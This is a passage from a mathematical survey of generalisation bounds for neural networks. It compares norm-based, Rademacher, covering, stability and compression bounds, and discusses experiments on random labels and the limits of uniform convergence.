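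A second version limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. It applies to any 1-Lipschitz φ with φ(0) = 0, and its factor for depth D and input dimension d is 2√(D + 1 + log d). The log d term comes from the ℓ1 limit, as in the linear case.

### Can the depth disappear altogether?

It can if the norms satisfy a strong condition, namely that the product of Frobenius norms is at most F and the product of spectral norms is at least Γ. Every ratio ‖Aᵢ‖_F/‖Aᵢ‖ is at least 1, and the ratios multiply to at most F/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (F/Γ)^(1/r). This bound is close to 1 when r is large.

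A matrix whose Frobenius norm nearly equals its spectral norm is close to rank one. If we replace it with a rank-one matrix, only one number passes through that layer, and everything after it is a Lipschitz function of that number. The network then behaves like one with at most r layers, followed by a function of one variable. The replacement adds an error of order √(log(F/Γ)/r), while the complexity of r layers is of order √(r/n). Balancing the two gives a bound of order n^(−1/4) that does not contain D.

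Because of its slower rate, this version improves on √(D/n) only for extremely deep networks. At n = 60,000, the network needs more than about 9,000 layers, counting the theorem's (log n)^(3/4) factor but no other constants. Golowich and colleagues describe the assumption as quite restrictive in practice, because a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer already makes the product 2^D.

### Which route gives the smaller bound

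The answer depends more on the weight matrices than on the method of proof. The table compares the main terms for two networks with D = 5, h = 1,024 and n = 60,000. It omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a 1-Lipschitz loss.

In the first network, from Long and Sedghi, every layer starts as the identity. Training adds a Hadamard matrix (one with entries of ±1 and perpendicular rows) divided by √h, which moves the layer by 1 in spectral norm and changes every unit. In the second network, the reference matrices are zero, and each layer has rank one and spectral norm 1, spread evenly over its units.

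| Bound | Main term | Every direction changes | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Sedghi: parameters and distance | √(pβ/n) | 21 | 21 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky: (2,1) norms | R/√n | about 750 | 1.5 |
| Golowich and colleagues: Frobenius norms | F√(D/n) | 1.7 million | 0.009 |

The order of the three bounds reverses between the two columns. Long and Sedghi's bound is the same in both because it depends on the total number of parameters, whether or not the learner uses them all. The other two bounds are smaller when the weight matrices act in few directions, and the Frobenius bound shrinks the most because its reductions multiply across the layers.

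The Rademacher route has a smaller explicit dependence on the depth D, with a factor of √D compared with at least D^(3/2) for the covering bound with zero reference matrices. Both bounds also contain a product of norms that can grow exponentially with depth.

The covering bound depends less on width than the Frobenius bound when a network has more than two layers and its matrices act in many directions. It then contains one factor of h because the layers' contributions add, whereas in the Frobenius bound they multiply to give h^(D/2). For a fully connected network with 32 layers of width 4,096 in which every layer resembles the identity, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of the covering bound falls to 1 at about 5 × 10¹¹ examples and that of the Frobenius bound at about 10¹¹⁷.

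Covering arguments also work with reference matrices, but the Rademacher argument above does not, because it relies on moving all the weight in a layer to one unit. This is impossible if every unit has to stay near its initial weights.

The number of classes k matters because the network has one output for each class, and the loss depends on all of them. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, and the margin is the correct class's output minus the largest of the others. The vector version of contraction, which uses a separate sign for each output, introduces a factor of √k when the function class limits the joint norm of all the weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky cover all the outputs together, and note that working directly with covers seems essential for avoiding an explicit factor of this kind.

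Linear predictors show the difference. Let each class have its own weight vector, and let the k vectors together have Euclidean norm at most 10. The correction argument from the section on distances still works if each correction specifies a class as well as an input and a sign. The number of corrections does not depend on k, so the metric entropy depends on k only logarithmically. Suppose the predictor has margin at least 1 on all 600,000 training examples. At 99 per cent confidence, the vector version of contraction bounds its error by 0.17 for 10 classes and 1.6 for 1,000. Bartlett's margin argument with this cover gives 0.30 and 0.34, and its bound is the smaller of the two beyond about 36 classes.

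However, the (2,1) norm can depend implicitly on k. For the last layer, it is the sum of the lengths of all k classes' weight vectors. If these vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the ratio ‖A_D‖₂,₁/‖A_D‖ is k.

### What the bounds track in trained networks

Even a vacuous bound can be informative if it rises and falls with the gap between test and training error. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested theirs on AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

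They then normalised each example's margin by dividing it by the network's complexity R and the size of the data, so larger values mean a smaller bound. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, and random labels made the margins much smaller on both. CIFAR-100, which divides similar images into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The bound thus ranked the tasks sensibly. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights had little effect on either the margins or the test error.

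Long and Sedghi instead varied the number of parameters, p, by training a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of channels. The gap stayed almost flat as p grew, and the distance from initialisation tended to fall. Over all their runs, the gap increased with the product of p and the distance, which is the main quantity in their bound. Only the trends are comparable, because the constant C in the bound is unspecified.

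The dependence on the number of examples, n, was much worse. In the experiments from the first section, Nagarajan and Kolter tested the (2,1) bound and a PAC-Bayes bound with similar terms, which is never smaller than the (2,1) bound up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 while the test error fell.

Their measurements of the norms explain the growth. The Euclidean distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the five spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. If all five layers contributed equally, each spectral norm grew as n^0.2, and the distance divided by the spectral norm also grew as n^0.2. Multiplying this by the product of spectral norms and dividing by √n gives

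n^(0.2 + 1 − 0.5) = n^0.7,

which is close to the measured rate. Almost all the damage therefore comes from the product. The count of examples in the denominator does its job, but the product of norms grows faster than √n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tried to fix the bounds, but a larger margin γ did not remove the growth. Replacing the initial weights with a better reference point did not look promising either. When they trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, the distance between the two results also increased with n. Any ball that contains the possible results of training must have a radius of at least half this distance, so moving its centre cannot stop its growth. The distance from initialisation also grew when they used the squared loss, for which the weights do not go to infinity.

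Since larger batches gave better behaviour, these results are evidence that the bounds can have the wrong trend under a standard way of training, not that they always do. (The next section turns to Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem about uniform convergence itself.)

### Two-layer networks measured from their initial weights

A newer bound is below 1 for some very wide networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer,

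f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x).

Let wⱼ⁰ be the initial weight vector of hidden unit j. Lei and Xie measure how far the hidden layer has moved by the path norm

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

A unit adds to κ only if it has moved and has a nonzero output weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most ‖v‖·‖W − W⁰‖_F, where W and W⁰ collect the current and initial hidden weights. κ can be much smaller than this bound. For example, if all output weights are 1/√h and only one unit has moved, κ is smaller by a factor of √h.

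For inputs of norm 1, the main part of the bound on the gap is of order

( ‖v‖·T + κ ) / √n,

apart from logarithms, where T² is the average over the training inputs of Σⱼ φ(wⱼ⁰·x)². The first term is the cost of learning the output weights while the hidden layer stays at its initial values. In that case the network is a linear predictor whose features are the initial hidden outputs. The second term is the cost of moving the hidden layer.

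The proof has to handle units that move by very different amounts. Lei and Xie first set aside the units that have barely moved, whose total contribution is small. They sort the rest into groups by distance, doubling the maximum distance from each group to the next. Within a group, dividing a unit's change in output by the distance it has moved gives a function of bounded complexity. Taking the worst case over all units and groups introduces only the square root of a logarithm of h into the bound. The argument does not require outputs to scale with the weights, so it works for any Lipschitz φ.

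They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. If the class limits ‖W − W⁰‖_F to R_W and ‖v‖ to R_V, then for inputs of norm 1,

R̂ ≥ R_V (R_W − r₀)/(4√(2n)) + R_V T/(2√(2n)),

where r₀ is the length of the shortest initial weight vector and R_W is at least r₀. The largest path norm in this class is R_W·R_V, so when R_W is well above r₀, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most constants and a logarithmic factor. Better proofs therefore cannot improve much on the bound for this class, although a smaller class might allow a smaller bound.

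An example shows why earlier bounds grow with the width h. Suppose the initial hidden weight vectors have length 1, the output weights are all ±1/√h, and training moves each hidden vector by 1/√h. The total movement ‖W − W⁰‖_F is then 1 for any width. The table below lists the part of each bound that matters for this comparison.

| Bound for two-layer networks | Quantity in the numerator | Size in the example |
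|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | √(dh) | √(dh) |
| Frobenius norms | ‖W‖_F ‖v‖ | about √h |
| Path norm measured from zero | Σⱼ ∣vⱼ∣ ‖wⱼ‖ | about √h |
| Covers with (2,1) norms | ‖W − W⁰‖₂,₁ ‖v‖ | √h |
| PAC-Bayes | √h ‖W − W⁰‖_F ‖v‖ | √h |
| Lei and Xie | ‖v‖·T + κ | T + 1 |

The comparison depends on T, which measures the total size of the initial hidden outputs. Lei and Xie argue that T does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard way of choosing random initial weights, and report measurements that agree.

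In their experiments, they trained ReLU networks to distinguish the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. They scaled every input to norm 1 and used stochastic gradient descent in batches of 256, repeating each run with five random seeds. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The hidden layer had between 64 and 262,144 units for MNIST, and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10.

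Lei and Xie then evaluated the bounds with all constants included, among them bounds based on VC dimension, Frobenius norms, (2,1) norms and PAC-Bayes. Only their own stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The largest MNIST network had about 268 million hidden-layer weights, or more than 20,000 for each training example. A bound proportional to √h would have grown by a factor of 64 from the narrowest network to the widest.

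The result shows that a uniform-convergence bound can be non-vacuous for a network with far more parameters than examples, without altering or compressing the network. But it concerns easy tasks and weights that have not moved far. In the full formula, κ + 1 has a coefficient of at least 2(2 + √5)/√n, or 0.074 for the MNIST sample, so the bound can be below 1 only if κ is below about 12. Stopping at a training error of 0.1 helps keep κ small, and training to a perfect fit could move the weights further.

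A bound just below 1 on the gap is also a weak guarantee in a two-class task. The experiments varied the width but not the number of examples, so they do not test for the trend that made the earlier bounds fail.

The theorem covers several classes, but the experiments had only two. The theorem is also limited to networks with one hidden layer, and Lei and Xie leave deep and convolutional networks as open problems. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, Trauger and Tewari's 2023 covering bounds do not depend on the length of the input sequence. Such bounds can still be vacuous if the norms of the weight matrices are large.

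## What happens when networks can fit anything, and when only reachable models are counted

Limiting the weights' norms is one way to shrink the class of networks a bound has to cover. Without such a limit, the class can fit almost any labels, and covering-number and Rademacher bounds are both vacuous.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on correctly labelled images and then on the same images with random labels. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and no data augmentation or weight decay.

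| Network | Parameters | Correct labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

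Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

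The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. If we divide the ten classes into two groups of five, a random label is equally likely to fall into either group, so a network that fits every random label also matches a random sign for every image. For classifiers that sort images into these two groups, R̂ is close to 1, so the bound on the generalisation gap for the 0–1 loss is about 1 before adding the confidence term.

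Covers do no better. Even if each parameter of the small Inception network contributed only one nat to the metric entropy, the counting term would be 4.1. Measuring distance on the sample does not help either. With R̂ close to 1, the single-cover bound gives

1 ≤ ε + √( 2 log N(ε) / n ),

so at ε = 1/2 the metric entropy is at least about n/8, and more data cannot make the bound informative.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. They choose a vector a for which the numbers a·xᵢ are all different, and sort the inputs by these numbers. The network has n hidden units max(0, a·x − bⱼ), with one threshold bⱼ just below each number. The first input activates only one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so we can choose the output weights one at a time to match each label. For 60,000 images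 with 784 pixels each, this takes 120,784 parameters.

Ordinary regularisation did not explain the difference between correct and random labels. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the small Inception and fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, although the small AlexNet did not. With correct labels, removing both weight decay and random cropping reduced Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent.

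*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results rule out a simple model class. If training could reach only a simple class, the gap between training and expected loss would be small whatever the labels were. Random labels force the expected loss to be high, so the training loss would have been high too, but it was close to zero. This argument covers all the networks that training can reach with any labels, so those it reaches with correct labels could still form a much smaller class.

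### The smallest class that training can reach

Nagarajan and Kolter tested this possibility in its most favourable form. They fix the data distribution and the training algorithm, and consider collections of samples with total probability at least 1 − ζ. For each collection, they keep only the models that training returns on those samples, and take the largest absolute difference between expected and training loss over all these models and samples. The smallest such value across collections is a lower limit on any two-sided uniform bound over a fixed class that covers what the algorithm returns. They prove that even this quantity can be close to 1 for a learner with almost no error.

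In their linear example, each input has a few signal coordinates and a large number q of noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it reveals the label. The noise part ξ is Gaussian with variance 32/q in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. It is independent of the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes a gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y·f(x). The resulting weight vector has

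signal part 2nu, noise part Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ.

The signal contributes 2nu·2u = 4 to y·f(x) on every example, but the contribution of the noise varies.

| Example | Signal | Noise | y·f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a new example, the noise contribution has standard deviation 32√(n/q). With n = 60,000 and q = 1 billion noise coordinates, this is 0.25, so the classifier almost never misclassifies one. Yet it misclassifies every example in S′, the noise-reversed copy of its training sample S.

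A uniform bound cannot exclude S′ as an improbable sample, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and S′ therefore has the same distribution as S. If ζ is at most 1/4, S and S′ each fall outside the chosen collection with probability at most 1/4. With enough noise coordinates, the learner's other guarantees fail with small probability. So for some sample S, both S and S′ are in the collection, the classifier trained on S has expected loss at most ε, and its loss on S′ is 1. The uniform bound must then be at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds once q is at least of order both n log(n/ζ) and n log(1/ε).

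The failure is in the harmless direction, because the average loss on S′ is far above the expected loss. A bound only on the expected loss minus the training loss would avoid the problem, since every model in the reduced class has an expected loss of at most ε. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques bound both directions. For example, symmetrisation bounds the largest gap in either direction by the same quantity, 2R, so 2R is at least about 0.99 in the linear example when ζ = 0.01. Covering arguments based on Hoeffding's inequality also bound both directions equally. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous here too, even though they are usually stated in one direction.

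The weight norm also grows with n in this example. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the linear Rademacher bound on R̂ is about 34 for every sample size. After dividing by the training margin of 36, the bound on the gap is still about 1.9.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in a standard way. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They used n training examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and reversed its label, which produces a sample with the same distribution. The trained network misclassified every point in this new sample. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with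 small, sample-specific distortions around the training points.

These results concern particular constructions and training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with weight decay. In their survey, Leroux and colleagues go beyond the theorem by claiming that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise noise. The theorem does not depend on memorising noise, since every model in the reduced class has a small expected loss. Lei and Xie's bound for two-layer networks, from the previous section, is a counterexample to the survey's claim because it is non-vacuous.

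### Bounding a simpler model instead

Uniform convergence can still help if we apply it to a simpler model that behaves like the trained one. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, call this simpler model a surrogate. If h is the trained model and s the surrogate, then

L(h) = [L(h) − L(s)] + [L(s) − L̂(s)] + L̂(s).

The surrogate may fit the training data worse than h, but its gap must be easy to bound. In the linear example, we can get a surrogate by setting the noise weights to zero. It outputs 4y on every example, so its training loss and gap are both 0. The remaining difference L(h) − L(s) is the probability that the noise reverses a prediction, which is practically 0.

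Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered this simplified classifier, but argued that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises. Their theorem rules out a tight two-sided uniform bound that applies directly to the original. Negrea and colleagues accept that limit, and prove for a similar example that the trained classifier lies in no fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They still bound its error, using surrogates that remove the noise or average over part of the training data's randomness. The two groups therefore disagree about what counts as an explanation by uniform convergence.

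Another reply restricts the class to interpolators, which are models that fit the training data exactly. The pair that caused the trouble above then disappears, because a classifier trained on S does not fit S′. Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, study linear regression with Gaussian data and squared loss. Under conditions on the covariance of the inputs, every interpolator with norm at most B has an expected loss of at most about

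B² · E‖x‖² / n.

This bound can be small enough to show that the learner is nearly optimal even when the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance s², and the inputs are nearly perpendicular with squared length T. The smallest-norm interpolator is then about Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/T, and its squared norm is about ns²/T. The bound is (ns²/T)·T/n = s², which is the lowest expected loss any predictor can have. The constant matters because a bound twice as large would never fall below 2s², however much data the learner had. An earlier section showed that norms large enough to fit noisy labels keep the usual Rademacher bound from shrinking. Koehler and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the expected loss of interpolators with a constant close to 1.

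Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, study bounds that depend only on the returned model, the sample size and the confidence level. For a range of natural distributions, the smallest-norm interpolator's expected loss approaches the best possible, yet any valid bound of this kind that meets a mild condition must sometimes exceed that loss by a constant. This is compatible with the result for interpolators because that result also uses the average squared length of the inputs and assumes that the data are Gaussian.

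### Sets that depend on the data

A more direct approach bounds the gap over the set W of models that one training run visits. Symmetrisation no longer works, because W depends on the sample, and swapping a training example for a fresh one may change W.

If the learner picks the best of the 1,024 coin-tossing classifiers from the first section, W has one member. Its Rademacher complexity is 0 and its covering number is 1, but the gap may still be 1/2. Neither quantity accounts for how much the choice of W depended on the data.

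Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, measure this dependence by comparing two distributions over sets of models. The prior π is fixed before seeing the data, and ρ_S is the distribution of the visited set after training on S. The dependence term is

I = log( ρ_S(W) / π(W) ),

with densities in place of probabilities where necessary. It is large if training on this sample made the visited set much more likely than the prior did.

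For a loss in [0,1] and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, the Rademacher form of their bound is

gap ≤ 2R̂(W) + (I + log(1/ζ))/λ + 9λ/(8n)

for every model in W, with probability at least 1 − ζ. Here R̂(W) is the complexity of the losses of the models in W. If the loss is also L-Lipschitz in the parameters, the covering form is

gap ≤ 2Lδ + 2√( 2 log N_δ(W) / n ) + (I + log(1/ζ))/λ + Cλ/n

for some constant C. It follows from the Rademacher form by bounding R̂(W) with a single cover. The two forms therefore differ only in how they measure complexity, and both need the same dependence term.

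The proof shows why I appears. For a fixed set V, let Φ be λ times the largest gap in V minus 2λR̂(V). By symmetrisation, the mean of Φ is at most 0. Replacing one example changes Φ by at most 3λ/n, so the argument behind McDiarmid's inequality gives

E exp(Φ) ≤ exp( 9λ²/(8n) ).

This remains true if we draw V from π, because π does not depend on the sample. If we draw the set from ρ_S instead, subtracting I in the exponent corrects for the change of distribution, so E exp(Φ − I) has the same upper bound. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its mean, then gives the theorem. When W is a fixed set, I is 0 and we recover the ordinary Rademacher bound.

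The complexity term 2R̂(W) is small for a real training run. A run of 5,000 steps visits at most 5,000 models, so Massart's lemma bounds the term by 0.037 for n = 50,000, whatever the number of parameters. Almost all the remaining difficulty is in bounding I.

At the best λ, the other terms add up to 3√((I + log(1/ζ))/(2n)). This is below 1 only if I is below about 2n/9, or 0.22 nats per training example. A network that memorises random labels in ten classes must store at least log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per example, so for any prior, I is on average about ten times too large. The bound is vacuous, as it should be. Correct labels could make I far smaller, but we need a way to calculate it.

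### Noise as a way to calculate the dependence

Dupuis and colleagues can calculate the dependence for Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. Suppose each step moves the parameters by −ηg, where g is the gradient, and adds noise of variance ησ² to every coordinate. As a prior, use the same random walk without the gradients. Each step then shifts a Gaussian by ηg, which adds η‖g‖²/(2σ²) to the average value of I. Over T steps, the total is at most

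Σₖ η E‖gₖ‖² / (2σ²).

This formula does not contain p, but with this prior a small total requires a lot of noise, and the movement from that noise grows with p. If every gradient has length G, the gradient steps move the parameters by at most ηTG in total. The noise acts on all p coordinates, so it alone moves the parameters by about σ√(pηT). Keeping I below 2n/9 therefore makes the movement from noise at least 1.5√(p/n) times the largest possible movement from the gradients. This factor is 8.6 for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10.

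A better prior follows the gradient of the expected loss. Nobody can run that process, but it does not depend on the sample, so the proof allows it. The dependence then involves only the difference between the training gradient and the expected gradient, which should shrink as n grows. For losses that are L-Lipschitz in the parameters, the main terms of the resulting bound are of order

√( log(1/ζ)/n ) + ηTL²/(σ²n),

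in addition to the complexity term. For the optimisers that practitioners normally use on deep networks, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, Leroux and colleagues report no usable bound on the dependence.

### Replacing the dependence with stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, use stability instead. They assume that changing J training examples changes the visited set only slightly. More precisely, for each model chosen from one set, there is a counterpart in the other whose loss on any example differs by at most Jβ on average over the algorithm's randomness. If J divides n, then

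E[largest gap in W] ≤ 2E[R̂_J(W)] + 2Jβ,

where R̂_J is the complexity of W on J fresh examples.

The proof replaces J training examples with fresh ones, which changes the losses by at most Jβ. The resulting set of models does not depend on the J examples removed, so symmetrisation can be applied to them. A small J keeps the stability term small but leaves few examples for the complexity term. With J = 1 and a single returned model, the complexity is 0 and we get an ordinary stability bound. With J = n and a fixed set of models, β is 0 and we get the Rademacher bound. If β is of order 1/n, the best J is of order n^(2/3), and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

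Tuci and colleagues also bound R̂_J by the geometry of the training path. Minkowski dimension is of little use here because any finite set of models has dimension 0. One of their alternatives is the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the visited parameter vectors. Models that lie close together add little to this length, so a long run that stays in one region can have low complexity.

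They used the simpler bound from Massart's lemma, 2√(2 log T/J) + 2Jβ, for their numerical estimates. They trained a vision transformer for CIFAR-100 and a graph network for a version of MNIST, then fine-tuned each for 500 steps on new data. For the transformer, the largest measured gap during fine-tuning was between 6 and 13 per cent, while the estimated bounds were between 68 and 105 per cent. For the graph network, the gaps were about 5 per cent and the bounds were between 48 and 76 per cent. The bound was below 100 per cent in six of the eight settings.

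These figures are not guarantees. The theorem limits only the average over samples, and it requires β to be the largest possible change in loss over all examples. Tuci and colleagues estimated β from 500 held-out examples, which they acknowledge underestimates it.

The assumption must also hold for any two data sets that differ in J examples, whatever their labels. Zhang and colleagues observed training procedures that fit random labels in ten classes. The final model then has a gap of about 0.9, so the theorem with J = 1 implies that β is at least 0.45. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to uniform stability in general, because uniform stability cannot distinguish correct labels from random ones. The small estimates of β may therefore be realistic for a short fine-tuning run on correctly labelled data, but they cannot describe full training that can memorise random labels.

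### Complexity measured through the algorithm

We can avoid a separate dependence term by enlarging the set so that symmetrisation still applies. We draw two samples of n examples and pair them up. Picking one example from each pair gives 2ⁿ possible training sets, and we collect the models that the algorithm returns on all of them. Exchanging the two examples in a pair does not change this collection, so the collection's Rademacher complexity on the sample bounds the average gap.

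Foster and colleagues (2019) use constructions of this kind, as do Sachs and colleagues (2023) in their algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity. These can succeed where a fixed class fails, as in the linear example with a billion noise coordinates. The double sample there contains no noise-reversed examples, and nearly all the collected classifiers' predictions on it are correct by a wide margin, so the complexity is close to 0. But computing it directly would require 2ⁿ training runs, as Tuci and colleagues point out, so it is useful only where someone can analyse the algorithm by hand.

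Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, define a quantity that is easier to compute but answers a different question. They fix the current state of training and consider the set U of updates that an optimiser could make next. For a batch of b examples, let ξᵢ be the difference between the gradient on example i and its average over all examples. Their directional complexity is

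E sup over u in U of | (1/b) Σᵢ σᵢ ξᵢ·u |.

On average, the largest error in the batch gradient along any possible update is at most twice this quantity. A high-probability version of this bound, together with a limit on the curvature of the loss, guarantees how much one step will reduce the expected loss. This guarantee does not bound the trained network's generalisation gap. It also requires each batch to consist of fresh examples, so it does not cover repeated passes over the same data.

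The number of parameters can matter here too. Adam's first step moves nearly every parameter by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If noise could reverse many of those signs, U resembles a box, and the complexity is a sum of gradient noise over all coordinates. The same kind of sum produced the factor of p when we limited each weight of a linear predictor separately.

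The table summarises what practitioners can calculate for the bounds on data-dependent sets.

| Bound | Complexity term | How it accounts for dependence on the data | What is computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, Rademacher form | R̂ of the visited models | I | Complexity for any finite run; I for training with added Gaussian noise |
| Random sets, covering form | log N_δ of the visited models | I | As above, but the rounding term needs a Lipschitz constant |
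| Stability | R̂ on J fresh examples | 2Jβ | Complexity by Massart's lemma; β from theory in special cases, otherwise only an optimistic estimate |
| Algorithm-dependent complexity | R̂ over models from 2ⁿ training sets | Built into the larger set | Only by mathematical analysis of the algorithm |

### Guarantees for particular trained networks

The most informative numbers for large networks come from methods that charge each model for its own complexity instead of bounding the worst model in a fixed class. Compression bounds do this with a code chosen before seeing the data, in which no model's description is the beginning of another's. If a model's description has l bits, we allow its bound to fail with probability ζ·2^(−l). These probabilities add up to at most ζ, so with probability at least 1 − ζ every encodable model satisfies

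gap ≤ √( (l log 2 + log(1/ζ)) / (2n) ).

This is the finite-class bound with the failure probability divided unequally. Shorter descriptions get a larger share, so their bounds are smaller. With n = 50,000 and ζ = 0.01, the bound is below 0.1 only if the description fits in about 180 bytes.

A trained network usually has a much longer description, so most compression bounds apply only to a compressed version of it. PAC-Bayes bounds normally apply to a randomised version. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, transfer such guarantees to the original network. If the original f makes a mistake on an example, then either the surrogate h also makes a mistake or the two disagree. Hence

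error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires new examples but not their labels. The method places no conditions on how f was trained. The table gives its 99 per cent confidence bounds on the error of a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
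|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | Randomised network, pretrained on part of the data | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compression | Pretrained network with a compressed adjustment | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | Network trained on examples chosen by an algorithm | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Norm-based bound | None | 3.1 × 10⁸% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
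| Measured test error of f | None | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Every surrogate gives a non-vacuous bound, while the norm-based bound on the same CIFAR-10 network is too large by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. However, held-out data accounts for much of this result. For the compression bound on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues pretrained the surrogate on half of the training set and computed the bound on the other half. The compressed adjustment took only about 30 bytes and improved the network little, if at all. The bound therefore mostly shows that the pretrained network was already accurate on data not used in pretraining.

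The random-subset method gives the smallest bounds in the table. It relies entirely on held-out data, because it tests the surrogate on the examples left out of the surrogate's training. The disagreement set for CIFAR-10 had about 9,000 images. If those images were labelled, and the original network's error on them matched its test error, they alone would be enough to bound the network's error at around 7.4 per cent by Hoeffding's inequality. The method is useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. It does not identify which property of training made the original network generalise.

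Bazinet and colleagues also applied compression to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained a surrogate to imitate each model on unlabelled reviews, using SubLoRA (Lotfi and colleagues, 2024), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small adjustment that has a short description. They measured error with a Huber loss that cannot exceed 0.18.

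| Model | Size of the surrogate's adjustment | Measured loss of the original | Bound on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2.02 KB | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 2.04 KB | 0.010 | 0.152 |

The GPT-2 bound is non-vacuous but excludes little, since it is 84 per cent of the largest possible loss. It is this loose partly because the surrogate was also trained on the unlabelled reviews. The proof must therefore cover every surrogate that training could have produced, and the description's length is counted twice, once in the surrogate's own bound and again in the disagreement term. Both bounds apply to the models' error at classifying reviews, not at predicting text.
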